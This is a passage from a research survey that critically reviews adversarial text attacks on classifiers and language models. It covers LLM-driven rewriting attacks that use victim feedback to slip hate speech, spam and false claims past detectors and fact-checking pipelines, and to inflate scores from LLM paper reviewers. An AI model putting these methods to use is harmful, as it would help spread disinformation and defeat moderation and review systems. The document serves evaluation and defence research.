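PromptAttack's success rate against the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was 75.2% on short film reviews and averaged 48.3% across six test sets. The other five test sets consist of sentence pairs, mostly from entailment tasks. The table shows how often some of the instructions succeeded individually when the model also received five examples of the requested change.

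| Instruction | Film reviews | Average of the other five test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Change up to two letters | 18.9% | 16.1% |
| Replace up to two words with synonyms | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| Add up to two neutral words | 33.7% | 9.3% |
| Paraphrase the sentence | 39.2% | 10.1% |
| Change the syntax | 48.9% | 10.6% |

Rewriting whole sentences worked better than replacing words with synonyms on every test set, but the lead was large only on film reviews. On the other test sets, changing two letters worked better than paraphrasing or changing the syntax.

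Some of the high success on film reviews may come from rewrites that change the true label. PromptAttack prompts a language model for a text that has the same meaning as the original but belongs to a different class. These two demands conflict, and a model that follows the second may reverse the reviewer's opinion. The attack relies on an automatic similarity filter to catch such cases.

Llama 2, from July 2023, was easier to fool than GPT-3.5. PromptAttack's average success rate was 50.8% against the version with 7 billion parameters and 63.2% against the version with 13 billion.

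### Attackers that respond to failure

PromptAttack rarely succeeded against the next generation of models. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested it on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B (April 2024), and it succeeded on at most 1.2% of texts. They had switched off its similarity filters, which should have made success easier.

Their own two attacks use feedback. In the dynamic attack, one language model explains why the victim probably chose its label. A second turns this explanation into instructions for rewriting the specific text, and a third follows them. A fourth scores the rewrite's similarity to the original from 1 to 10. If the victim still predicts the correct label or the similarity is too low, the process repeats, for up to eight rounds. The static attack leaves out the first two models, so the rewriting model is told only whether its last attempt fooled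 the victim and whether it was similar enough.

In the main experiment, the same model acted as attacker, similarity checker and victim, with a different prompt for each role. The goal of every attack was to make harmful texts look harmless. The table shows the attacks' success rates.

| Texts | GPT-4o, dynamic | GPT-4o, static | GPT-4o, PromptAttack | Llama-3-70B, dynamic | Llama-3-70B, static | Llama-3-70B, PromptAttack |
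|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 25.3% | 1.0% | 63.5% | 74.0% | 0% |
| Other spam | 47.4% | 44.1% | 0% | 61.3% | 75.4% | 0% |
| Hate speech | 96.8% | 92.0% | 0% | 98.9% | 89.7% | 1.1% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0% | 86.0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| False political claims | 65.5% | 63.1% | 1.2% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The dynamic attack cost about 7 cents per text with GPT-4o, and the static attack about 1.5 cents. With GPT-4o, the dynamic attack was clearly worth the extra cost only on spam text messages.

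Sultana and colleagues conclude that newer language models generalize too well for small changes to mislead them. That is plausible, but the tasks changed along with the models. The 2023 tests included film reviews and pairs of sentences, many of them borderline. The 2025 tests deliberately used clear cases, such as comments labelled severely toxic and political claims that fact-checkers had given their worst rating. In these tests, the models resisted both word edits and whole rewrites, unless the rewrite addressed the reason for the label. PromptAttack failed even though its nine instructions include paraphrasing and changing the syntax.

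### Rewrites that remove the offence

Hate speech and toxic comments are often labelled as such because of the abuse they contain. One tweet called a woman a "bitch" and rated her 6 out of 10. The dynamic attack's instructions were to write a respectful version without offensive language, and the resulting tweet said "this person is a 6". A toxic comment full of swearing became a firm complaint that someone was harming Wikipedia's credibility. Many readers would no longer call either text hateful or toxic, which would make both invalid adversarial examples.

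Sultana and colleagues inspected the rewrites by hand and acknowledged such "neutralizing effects." They also found that the attacks often replaced spam's links and phone numbers with placeholders, which a spammer would have to put back, and sometimes inserted fictional scenarios into false claims. In one of their examples, an attack changed the claim that a congressman "is responsible for" a federal loan guarantee to a failed solar company to say that he "supported" it, which needs a different fact-check.

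The similarity checker missed many of these changes. When Llama-3-70B played all the roles, the static attack did better on spam than the more elaborate dynamic one. But many of its rewrites were much shorter than the originals and contained only fragments of them, and Llama had still given them high similarity scores. A fragment of a spam message may contain nothing that a reader would recognize as spam. Llama's scores were also crude, since it gave every pair of texts either 1 or 2, or at least 6.

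A further experiment suggests how much a lenient checker can add to the success rate. Llama-3-70B was again the victim, but GPT-4o took over the dynamic attack's other roles, including the similarity check. Success fell from 100% to 60.9% on false political claims and from 86% to 53% on toxic comments. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o checked similarity more strictly, since it is the stronger writer and would otherwise be expected to do better. However, the experiment changed the writer and the checker together.

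Two other results are also consistent with many of the examples being invalid. The dynamic attack's hate speech rewrites fooled a separate hate speech classifier every time, as they would if they were no longer hate speech. Paraphrasing each rewrite before classification, as a defence, restored the original label for only 1% to 2% of the dynamic attack's hate speech rewrites, compared with 16% to 25% of its spam rewrites. This could be because paraphrasing can't bring back an insult that the attack has removed. The paper has no human labels for the rewrites, so the attacks' validity is unknown.

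### Ten attempts against a fact-checking pipeline

The two-agent attack by Bethany and colleagues has stricter checks and a harder target, fact-checking pipelines. These pipelines search for evidence about a claim, then use a model to decide whether the evidence supports it. An attack can succeed by disrupting either step.

Both agents are GPT-4o. The first rewrites the claim, and the rewrite then has to pass four checks:

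1. The embeddings of the two texts have a cosine similarity of at least 0.61.
2. BERTScore, which compares the texts word by word using embeddings, is at least 0.77.
3. GPT-4o finds that the core assertion is unchanged.
4. GPT-4o-mini finds the text grammatical and coherent.

If the rewrite fails a check or the pipeline still gives the right verdict, the second agent uses the earlier attempts and their results to revise the first agent's instructions. The attack ends after ten attempts. In one example, the first rewrite was too different from the original claim, the second passed the checks but didn't change the verdict, and the third succeeded.

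The test used 500 political claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. One pipeline, Verifact, combines Google searches with GPT-4o-mini (July 2024). A second combines Google searches with Qwen2-VL-72B (2024). The third is Perplexity's Sonar, probably the 2025 version, which searches the web itself. ClaimBuster, a much older system, looks for matching words. The table shows success rates.

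| Attack | Verifact | Qwen2-VL pipeline | Perplexity | ClaimBuster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, all earlier attempts | 40.34% | 30.35% | 19.95% | 97.02% |
| Two agents, latest attempt only | 39.56% | 25.00% | 18.14% | 93.05% |
| Rewriting agent alone | 35.92% | 20.11% | 14.55% | 95.02% |
| CLARE | 1.46% | 3.90% | 0.46% | 26.56% |
| TextFooler | 2.18% | 3.09% | 1.16% | 23.93% |
| Two agents, with the defence described below | 20.77% | 10.57% | 10.43% | 58.28% |

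On the three modern pipelines, the full attack succeeded on 19.95% to 40.34% of claims, while none of the four token-level attacks exceeded 3.90%. Revising the instructions helped most against the Qwen2-VL pipeline, where it added about 10 percentage points over the rewriting agent alone. That agent also had up to ten attempts, but with the same instructions each time.

The 97.02% on ClaimBuster overstates the attack's success. The system often replied that it had too little information about a reworded claim, and Bethany and colleagues counted this reply as an error. Such a reply is at best a partial success for an attacker who wants a false claim to pass as true.

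The modern pipelines weren't very accurate even before the attack. About 85% of the claims in the dataset are false, so a program that labelled everything false would be right about that often. Perplexity was right 86.2% of the time, Verifact 82.4% and the Qwen2-VL pipeline 71.2%. Their verdicts may also vary between queries, because they depend on live searches and generated text. Submitting the original claim ten times would have shown how many wrong verdicts come from this variation alone, but the paper reports no such test.

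### Why the comparison with word replacement is uneven

TextFooler and CLARE need confidence scores, which the pipelines don't provide. Bethany and colleagues therefore ran the token-level attacks against a substitute, a RoBERTa classifier (2019) that they had trained on similar political claims, and tested whether the altered claims also fooled the pipelines. The substitute classifies a claim by its wording and doesn't look anything up, so there is no particular reason to expect a word swap that fools it to mislead a system that searches the web. The two agents, by contrast, received verdicts from the pipeline they were attacking.

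The limit of ten queries also favours the agents. The original claims average 103 characters, or about 17 words, so if the limit applied to queries to the substitute, TextFooler would have run out of queries while still ranking the words.

Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. They argue that whole-sentence rewriting accounts for most of the gap, because the rewriting agent alone reached 14.55% to 35.92%. But that agent also had direct access to the pipelines, so its result shows only that the revised instructions aren't essential. To separate the effects of rewriting and access, the researchers could have had the agents develop their rewrites against the RoBERTa substitute too. They could also have run a hard-label attack such as LBA directly on the pipelines, though ten queries would be very few for it. The large gap is therefore weak evidence that these pipelines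 are more vulnerable to whole rewrites than to word swaps.

### What the successful rewrites have in common

The agents' successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals and had a reading level of about college rather than eighth grade. They also contained more hedging words, such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially".

Hedging can change what a claim asserts, although Bethany and colleagues regard it as a change of style. "The senator reportedly took a bribe" is true if someone has reported it, even if the senator took nothing. GPT-4o checked the rewrites for changes to the core assertion, but a separate instance of GPT-4o had written them. Three people rated 200 pairs of claims to set the thresholds for the two similarity scores. Nobody rated the successful rewrites, so the attack's validity is unknown.

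The defence exploits the difference in style by having GPT-4o rewrite every incoming claim in simple, direct language without ambiguous qualifiers. The pipeline then checks the simplified version. The defence cut the attack's success rate by 65% on the Qwen2-VL pipeline and by nearly half on Verifact and Perplexity.

Simplification may work less well in practice, because the attack had not adapted to it. If all ten of an attacker's attempts went through the simplifier, the attacker might find rewrites that survive it. Bethany and colleagues also don't report how simplification affects the verdicts on ordinary claims. It could make a true claim false by deleting a "reportedly" that the claim needs.

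### Synonyms, paraphrases and persuasion side by side

Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* by applying several kinds of rewrite to the same claims. They focused mainly on persuasive language and had Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, rewrite each claim with 15 techniques from research on propaganda, such as slogans, appeals to patriotism and deliberately vague wording.

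The victim models were RoBERTa, Llama-3-8B (April 2024) and Mistral-7B (May 2024), all trained to decide whether a claim is true. The table shows their accuracy on short claims about facts in Wikipedia when they also received the relevant evidence; lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Rewrite | RoBERTa | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 90.3% | 91.4% |
| Synonyms for about a tenth of the words | 84.5% | 81.5% | 83.3% |
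| Back-translation through German | 92.2% | 87.9% | 89.1% |
| Plain paraphrase | 91.2% | 86.7% | 87.6% |
| Persuasion, average of 15 techniques | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.0% |
| Persuasion, most damaging of 15 techniques | 16.4% | 12.7% | 15.0% |

Replacing words with synonyms harmed all three classifiers, including the two language models, more than back-translation or plain paraphrasing did. None of these three attacks used feedback, so rewriting the whole sentence doesn't seem to be an advantage in itself. The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) also describes tests in which language models remained vulnerable to small edits. Llama 3 was the most vulnerable, while Mistral did better when it reasoned step by step.

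But some of the synonym attack's success may come from bad replacements. It picks words at random and takes synonyms from WordNet without checking whether they fit the context. The claims average about eight words, so one wrong word can easily change the fact being claimed. Leite and colleagues checked by hand only whether the persuasive rewrites kept their labels.

The last row of the table isn't comparable with the others because it assumes an attacker who submits all 15 versions of a claim, sees the victim's confidence in each, and keeps the most damaging one. The other attacks got one attempt per claim. An attacker with 15 plain paraphrases to choose from would also have done better than the table shows. The average over the 15 techniques is a fairer figure, and by that measure persuasion still did more damage than synonym substitution.

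Most of this damage consisted of true claims that the classifier labelled false. When RoBERTa had the evidence, the average persuasive rewrite turned 39.2% of its correct "true" verdicts into "false", but only 7.0% of its correct "false" verdicts into "true". Someone spreading disinformation wants false claims to be labelled true. The most effective technique for this was vague wording, which succeeded 38% of the time.

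### Whether the rewrites still make the same claim

Leite and colleagues had a trained annotator label 690 persuasive rewrites, 30 for each of 23 techniques. The annotator saw the evidence but not the original claim. The team dropped the eight techniques whose rewrites kept the original label at most 80% of the time. Of the rewrites from the other 15 techniques, 90.2% kept the label, 1.6% had the opposite label, and 8.2% had too little evidence to decide.

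These rates cover rewrites in general, and successful rewrites are more likely to be invalid. On average, 9.8% of rewrites failed to keep their label, more than the 7.0% of false claims that the average technique got classified as true. Invalid rewrites could therefore account for most or all of these successes. They can't easily account for the 38% success rate of vague wording, since 28 of the 30 vague rewrites in the sample kept their label.

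There are too many errors on true claims for most of them to be invalid, but the annotator judged only the central fact of each claim, whereas RoBERTa had no instruction to ignore the rest. If a rewrite adds that "everyone is celebrating" a true fact, the evidence doesn't support the addition, so RoBERTa's answer of "false" is less clearly a mistake.

A rewrite can also keep the original's label while making a different claim. One original said that the Malaysian plover's eggs are "incubated for 50 days". The vague version said that "the species" incubates its eggs for "approximately one and a half months". Both are false, because the evidence gives about 30 days, but a reader of the second version wouldn't know which bird it was about, and a fact-checker would have trouble finding the evidence. In a separate test of two search methods, vague wording prevented them from finding the right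 Wikipedia pages more than any other technique did.

In one published example, the dataset labels as false the claim that *Honeymoon* is Lana Del Rey's third major-label record. The attack rewrote the claim to say that "true fans" must recognize the album as such, and the classifier changed its verdict to true. The new verdict isn't an error, because the evidence printed beside the example also describes the album as her "third major-label record".

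Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply a stricter standard in *AtomEval*, which requires a rewrite to contain the original false claim. Their method splits the claim into subject, relation, object and details such as dates, and uses an entailment model to check whether each part follows from the rewrite. On 400 pairs, its results matched human experts' judgments 87.5% of the time.

For example, one rewrite changed the false claim that the film *Reign Over Me* dates from 2010 to say that it dates from 2007. The victim classifier stopped rejecting the claim, but 2007 is the right year, so the rewrite had corrected the mistake. A rewrite by GPT-4.1 kept the year 2010 and attributed it to "insider reports". Cen and colleagues count this rewrite as valid, although it hedges in the same way as many of the two-agent rewrites.

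The difference between the two standards is greatest for rewrites that leave out or weaken details. The most extreme case involved the 375 claims that the victim Gemma-7B (February 2024) had originally classified correctly. Rewrites of 294 of them (78.40%) succeeded by the usual measure, but only one rewrite (0.27%) both succeeded and kept the claim. The second figure is so low partly because these rewrites were supposed to remove details. The true label did not necessarily change each time, because a vaguer claim can still be false. But an attacker who wants to spread a particular falsehood gains nothing from a rewrite that no longer contains it.

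### People against a language model

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (October 2026), Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues had people and a language model attack the same classifier, which classifies personal stories as truthful or made up. The classifier was ModernBERT (December 2024), a newer relative of BERT, with an accuracy of 78%. The attacking model was Llama 3.3, also from December 2024.

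Both kinds of attacker had up to ten attempts per story and saw the victim's confidence after each one. They had to keep the story's meaning and stay within 20 words of its original length. The attacks used only stories that the victim had classified correctly with at least 80% confidence.

| Goal | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie read as truthful | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a truthful story read as a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

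People did about equally well in both directions, but Llama succeeded in only one. Pfründer and colleagues found that people changed their wording to suit the goal. To make a story sound false, for instance, they used more words about thinking, which researchers associate with lying. Llama used fewer of these words in both directions.

The team then asked Llama for a plain paraphrase, without mentioning deception. A single paraphrase got 35.4% of lies classified as truthful, compared with 53.8% for the first attempt of the attack. For getting truthful statements classified as lies, the rates were 0.8% and 0%, respectively. So a good part of Llama's success with lies comes from rewriting them at all. Anyone who uses a chatbot to polish a made-up story might get it past this classifier without trying to.

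Pfründer and colleagues suggest that Llama lacks a working idea of what deception sounds like, perhaps because its training rewards honesty. Alternatively, the classifier they attacked may treat a language model's usual style as a sign of truth. They tested only one classifier, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

In this study, 349 raters checked validity by judging whether each rewrite fitted a three-sentence summary of the original story. They weren't asked whether the story was true, because people detect lies barely better than chance. Llama's rewrites fitted as well as the originals, but people's rewrites fitted less well. The team excluded the 70 lowest-rated human attacks (24%), along with 52 of Llama's 330 attacks because at least one attempt was too short. The summaries left out most of a story's details, so a rewrite could change many of them and still fit.

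## How often the true label changes and how well the text reads

Most attack success rates count rewrites that change the true label along with the valid ones. Researchers have to ask readers to find out how many are invalid, and the share they find ranges from almost none to more than half. Among word-replacement attacks, the source of the new words seems to matter more than the search algorithm.

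### Why attacks change true labels

A search attack starts with the words that affect the prediction most. If the victim is a good sentiment classifier, these are often the words that tell a reader whether the review is positive. Lei, Cao and colleagues compared several attacks on a restaurant review that begins "The quality of the food has really plummeted". Their paper, *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation*, introduces PLAT, an attack that replaces whole phrases. CLARE changed "plummeted" to "soared" and TextFooler changed it to "engulfed", and the classifier labeled both versions positive. The review goes on to call the chowder "watery and gross", so CLARE's version contradicts itself, and a reader may not know how to label it.

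Antonyms fit the same contexts as the original word, so ordinary word embeddings and masked language models often produce them as substitutes. Counter-fitted embeddings do so less often.

A generator can change the true label by editing any part of the sentence. The T5 paraphraser, for instance, cut off complaints, added hints of praise and doubled negatives. MAYA swaps words and also paraphrases parts of sentences without regard to their context. It wrote that the food "has really last year was a big one for the fall", which is ungrammatical and no longer expresses the original criticism.

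As with StyleAdv, selecting the rewrites that change the prediction can make validity low even if the rewriting method is careful. Suppose a method changes the true label in a share a of its rewrites, and the victim's prediction changes for a share c of these. For the other rewrites, the prediction changes with probability e. If the attack tries one rewrite per text, its validity is

V = (1 − a)·e / [(1 − a)·e + a·c].

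With a = 5%, e = 5% and c = 90%, validity is 51%, even though 95% of all rewrites keep their true label. If a better victim model makes fewer real mistakes and e drops to 2%, validity falls to 30%.

### How readers judge word replacements

Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether two attacks preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28, and the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70. Both are below 4, the minimum that Morris and colleagues propose. They avoided asking how "similar" the texts were because people may call two sentences similar if only a few words differ, even when the meaning has changed.

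The grammar checker LanguageTool found 39% more errors in the rewrites than in the originals. Many were errors that people seldom make, such as "can't compares", a type that occurred 328 times in the rewrites and 25 times in the originals. Readers could tell TextFooler's rewrites of short film reviews from real reviews 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Those ratings concern meaning, which can change without affecting the true label. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), a different team from those behind PromptAttack or Rewrite and Rollback, asked about the label directly in *Elephant in the Room*. They ran six attacks on sentiment classifiers, and crowd workers rated the best three: TextFooler; HotFlip, which uses the gradient to choose swaps; and TYC, which shifts word vectors and substitutes the nearest real words. The ratings below are for short Yelp reviews, at settings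 that reduced an LSTM's accuracy from 97% to about 75%.

| | Same sentiment | Opposite sentiment | Cannot tell | Natural to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 86% | 6% | 7% | 72% |
| TextFooler | 69% | 21% | 10% | 74% |
| HotFlip | 57% | 27% | 15% | 48% |
| TYC | 33% | 33% | 34% | 28% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the attacks partly "cheat" by reversing the sentiment. Each row covers only 50 texts, so small differences mean little. TextFooler's rewrites probably seemed so natural because the attack changed few words at this setting.

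In the largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy surveyed 378 people about nine word-replacement attacks on sentiment classifiers built on DistilBERT. The texts had at most 50 words. Among these attacks, FGA is a faster version of the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues, IGA is another genetic attack, and PWWS and Kuleshov use greedy searches.

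| Attack | Source of new words | Readers chose the original label | Readers saw new grammar errors | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | Language model | 55.4% | 29.0% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | Language model | 55.4% | 16.4% | 55.9% |
| BERT-Attack | Language model | 71.1% | 55.4% | 63.9% |
| Particle swarm | HowNet | 63.5% | 39.1% | 68.5% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 48.0% | 65.5% |
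| FGA | Embedding neighbours | 84.2% | 34.5% | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | Embedding neighbours | 85.9% | 50.5% | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | Embedding neighbours | 86.8% | 43.9% | 63.9% |
| IGA | Embedding neighbours | 87.5% | 47.0% | 59.1% |
| Original texts | | 88.8% | | 21.4% |

The four attacks that use embedding neighbours all came close to the figure for original texts, whether their search was greedy or genetic, so counter-fitting seems to remove most of the harmful antonyms. The three attacks that use language models did much worse, and for BAE and CLARE the readers' answers were only slightly better than chance.

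CLARE also introduced the fewest grammar errors, so fluent replacements don't necessarily preserve the true label. A language model selects words that fit the sentence, and "soared" fits a sentence about food quality as well as "plummeted" does, even though it means the opposite.

Over all nine attacks, readers chose the original label for 71.9% of the rewrites. This doesn't mean that 28.1% were invalid, because readers also got 11.2% of the original texts wrong. If they misjudge rewrites equally often, the share v that kept its true label satisfies

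0.719 = 0.888v + 0.112(1 − v),

which gives v ≈ 78%. The same correction gives about 57% for BAE and CLARE and 96% for TextFooler. It is only rough, since awkward wording may also make readers guess more often.

TextFooler's result is much better in the study with 378 participants than in the one by Xu and colleagues. Xu's raters could answer "cannot tell", while the 378 participants had to choose positive or negative. The studies also used different texts and attacked different classifiers. The larger study's figure is probably more reliable because it had roughly 210 label judgments per attack.

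One of the survey's grammar results looks wrong. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers suspected 44.6% of the rewrites with grammar errors and 73.0% of those without. But the question was whether a text respects the rules of grammar, so "yes" means no errors, and the analysis may have reversed the answers. This would also explain why BERT-Attack supposedly had the fewest errors when readers saw the rewrite alone, but the most new errors when they saw it beside the original. The table above uses the side-by-side question, which doesn't have this problem.

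### TextFooler with stricter checks

Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's checks until people agreed, on average, that its rewrites preserved the meaning. The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, requires a similarity of at least 0.9 between each word and its replacement and at least 0.98 between the original and rewritten sentences. It also rejects any swap that adds an error detected by LanguageTool.

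Its success rate against BERT fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on short film reviews, from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews, and from 95.1% to 14.8% on the entailment dataset MNLI. The average meaning rating for the short reviews rose from 3.37 to 4.18, and readers' accuracy at spotting altered reviews fell to 58.8%.

Word similarity was the most restrictive check. Without it, the success rate on short reviews went back up to 52.9%, compared with 28.7% without the sentence check and 11.6% without the grammar check. A genetic search under all three checks succeeded on 12.0%, so the greedy algorithm wasn't the main reason for the low rate.

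The drop came mostly from stricter checks removing rewrites that altered the meaning or grammar but not the label, so it doesn't show that most of TextFooler's original successes were invalid. TextFooler succeeded on about 87 of every 100 short reviews that BERT classified correctly, and TFAdjusted on 11, a loss of 76. If 14% of TextFooler's successes were invalid, as the raw figure from the large survey suggests, that is only 12 of the 87, so at least 64 of the 76 lost examples had kept their true label. If only 69% of the successes kept their label, as in the study by Xu and colleagues, the number falls to about 49. These estimates combine different experiments, but both are well over half of the 76.

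TFAdjusted is therefore the better test for someone who wants faithful paraphrases, and its results suggest that BERT is fairly robust to such paraphrases when they only swap synonyms. A spammer who only needs the message to remain spam can use much looser checks.

### The examples discarded for AdvGLUE

AdvGLUE is a set of adversarial examples for testing language models on tasks such as sentiment and entailment. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) generated candidates with a range of attacks and discarded about 90% of them. They write in the abstract that around 90% of the examples changed the original meaning or misled human annotators, but their breakdown shows that automatic filters removed most of the discarded candidates before anyone read them.

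For word-level attacks on film reviews, 100 successful examples went through the filters as follows:

- 62 failed to fool the other two classifiers used in the selection.
- 16 changed more than 15% of the words.
- 8 got the same label from fewer than four of five raters.
- 4 got a clear majority for a different label.
- 10 remained.

Raters rejected 12 of the 22 examples they saw. Four (about 18%) had a clearly different label, and eight (about 36%) were too ambiguous for the raters to agree on.

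Even these shares may be too high for the attacks in general. The examples had to fool three classifiers, which favours invalid examples because they are likely to transfer well, as with CAT-Gen.

The raters' low agreement on many rewrites shows that these were unclear. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.74 on ordinary film reviews but only 0.20 on TextFooler's rewrites and 0.29 on SCPN's. It was 0.50 on TextBugger's, probably because its changes are mostly typos, which readers can correct as they read.

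AdvGLUE is one of the few projects in which the same pool of raters judged a sentence paraphraser, SCPN, and word-replacement attacks such as TextFooler. On film reviews, 10.5% of SCPN's successful examples passed all the filters, compared with 9.4% of TextFooler's. On MNLI, the figures were 7.7% and 2.5%. The MNLI difference is poor evidence that SCPN preserves labels better, because the limit on changed words, which removed 46% of TextFooler's MNLI examples, didn't apply to SCPN. Wang and colleagues instead kept the SCPN rewrites most similar to the originals.

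### Attacks on automated paper review

Two recent studies had people judge attacks on language models that review scientific papers. These models give scores rather than labels, so the closest equivalent of a valid attack is one that leaves the paper's claims unchanged.

*Breaking the Reviewer* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readers notice the attacks. In one task, 31 master's and PhD students saw an original paper beside an altered one and had to say which was which. In a second task, the students knew that a paper had been altered and looked for the altered paragraph.

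| Attack | Picked the altered paper | Found the paragraph | Average BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 50% | 8% | 0.98 |
| TextFooler | 63% | 26% | 0.99 |
| StyleAdv (biblical style) | 73% | 21% | 0.86 |

The BERTScores compare each altered sentence with its original. BERT-Attack's changes were the hardest to notice, but they didn't always preserve the meaning. In one example, the attack changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery", which reverses a technical term. A reader could easily miss this because the new sentence is just as fluent. Lin and colleagues didn't ask the students whether the papers still made the same claims.

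Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, checked whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning. In each of 32 rounds, a language model writes eight paraphrases of a paper's abstract, guided by the scores that the reviewing model gave earlier versions. The attack discards any paraphrase with a BERTScore below 0.85 or a perplexity more than 1.2 times the original's. Under the review criteria of one machine learning conference, the average score rose from 4.2 to as much as 6.4 out of 10. The reviewing models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Sonnet 4, all from 2025 or earlier.

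Three PhD students rated 64 abstracts per method on a scale from 0 to 2. The attack averaged 1.73 for meaning and 1.70 for naturalness, while plain paraphrases averaged 1.67 and 1.63. PAIR, an attack designed to make chatbots ignore their rules, averaged 0.57 for meaning.

Thirty-two rounds of feedback on the wording did not visibly harm the meaning, whereas attack training made the T5 paraphraser much less faithful. One possible reason is that the language models were stronger. Another is that an abstract is a small part of a paper, and reversing its claims would not obviously improve the score. A three-point scale may also be too coarse to capture a slightly exaggerated result. If no abstract got a 0, an average of 1.73 means that about a quarter of the ratings were 1, for a partial change in meaning.

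Kaneko didn't test word replacements, so the study can't show which family of attacks is more faithful to the original text. The linguists who compared TREPAT with other attacks, mostly word replacements, thought TREPAT preserved meaning better but had no consistent preference on naturalness.

### What the automatic checks miss

*Embedding similarity* works better for comparing whole attacks than for judging single rewrites. Xu and colleagues found that the average similarity of sentence embeddings broadly agreed with people's ratings of the three attacks. Word overlap did not agree with the ratings, since HotFlip scored 80 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures word overlap, though raters judged 81% of its rewrites to be bad paraphrases.

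Reversing the meaning of one word may barely lower a single rewrite's similarity score, while a faithful change of structure or style can lower it a lot. Similarity thresholds therefore tend to favour word replacements. A minimum BERTScore of 0.9, for example, would exclude StyleAdv's average rewrite in the paper-review study but accept BERT-Attack's. Morris and colleagues chose the 0.98 threshold for TFAdjusted from ratings of word swaps, so it might also reject many good paraphrases.

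*Entailment models* can accept rewrites that weaken or reframe a statement without contradicting it. In the experiment with the T5 paraphraser, every successful rewrite had passed an entailment check, but raters still judged many of the trained paraphraser's rewrites invalid, though not many of the untrained one's. So a check that works on ordinary paraphrases can fail often once an attack optimizes against the victim classifier.

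Using the same checks for every attack also doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. The T5 paraphraser could learn what the checks allow over many passes through its training data, while the search attacks carried nothing over from one text to the next.

*Grammar checks* don't match readers' judgments. In the survey of 378 people, LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the rewrites, while readers who also saw the original reported new errors in 40.6%. Trained grammaticality classifiers can be worse. Xu and colleagues found that one built on BERT rated strings of unrelated words as very acceptable.

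*Perplexity* and related scores only measure how probable a text is. Xu and colleagues replaced their grammaticality classifier with a score based on a language model's probabilities, and the scores mostly matched readers' judgments. But at one setting, the output of DeepFool, another attack that shifts word vectors, scored slightly higher than the original reviews, although it shared almost no word sequences with them.

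Which family seems to produce better text can also depend on the measure. Lei and colleagues measured perplexity and used LanguageTool to count how many errors each rewrite added on average. A negative average means that the rewrites had fewer errors than the originals.

| | Yelp, perplexity | Yelp, added errors | News, perplexity | News, added errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 51.5 | | 62.8 | |
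| TextFooler | 101.1 | 0.73 | 339.0 | 1.43 |
| CLARE | 65.2 | 0.08 | 97.2 | −0.03 |
| MAYA | 78.9 | 5.23 | 168.6 | 4.30 |
| StyleAdv | 132.0 | −0.64 | 111.3 | −0.31 |
| PLAT | 56.8 | 0.33 | 80.3 | 0.58 |

Rewriting whole sentences, as StyleAdv does, doesn't consistently produce more fluent text than replacing single words. On Yelp reviews, StyleAdv has the best grammar but the worst perplexity, so it would benefit from a limit on grammar errors but not from one on perplexity, which would count against it. On news, its perplexity is much lower than TextFooler's but higher than CLARE's. TextFooler and CLARE both replace single words, but CLARE takes its replacements from a language model.

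### PLAT's label filter

PLAT tests whether a new phrase is typical of texts with the original label, rather than using a similarity check. A parser first finds the phrases in a text, and the attack ranks them by how much hiding each one lowers the victim's confidence. The attack then replaces the most important phrase with a blank, and the language model BART generates up to 5,000 ways to fill it.

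The filter uses RoBERTa, which Lei and colleagues trained further to fill blanks in the task's texts, with a marker for the class in front of each text. RoBERTa can then estimate how probable a phrase is in, say, a negative review. For a new phrase b with the words z₁ … z_m, the likelihood under class y is

L(b, y) = Π P(z_k | the rest of the sentence, class y).

The filter compares this with the likelihood under the most probable other class:

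R = L(b, y) / max over y′ ≠ y of L(b, y′).

PLAT keeps the phrase if R is at least 1. From the remaining phrases, it picks the one that most lowers the victim's confidence in the true label. If the prediction doesn't change, it moves on to the next phrase.

Suppose "soared" has a probability of 0.002 in the negative version of the restaurant review and 0.03 in the positive version. Then R is about 0.07, and the filter rejects the word. For "somewhat plummeted", the probabilities might be 0.002 and 0.0003, so R is about 6.7 and the phrase passes. PLAT actually changed "has really plummeted" to "has also somewhat plummeted", which is still a complaint, but the victim classifier labelled the review positive.

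Raters judged 100 successful examples per attack on Yelp reviews. PLAT kept the original label in 77.1% of cases, compared with 53.5% for MAYA and 49.8% for CLARE. CLARE's result is close to the 55.4% in the larger survey. Only 39.8% of PLAT's examples kept the original meaning, so the filter seems to protect mainly the label, which it targets. The comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect, though, because PLAT also chooses and replaces phrases differently from MAYA and CLARE.

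The filter has two likely weaknesses. It checks the new phrase but not the one it replaces, so if a neutral phrase replaces a complaint, R may be close to 1 and the change may pass. The filter is also effectively a second classifier, so when its result for a rewrite conflicts with the victim's, either may be wrong.

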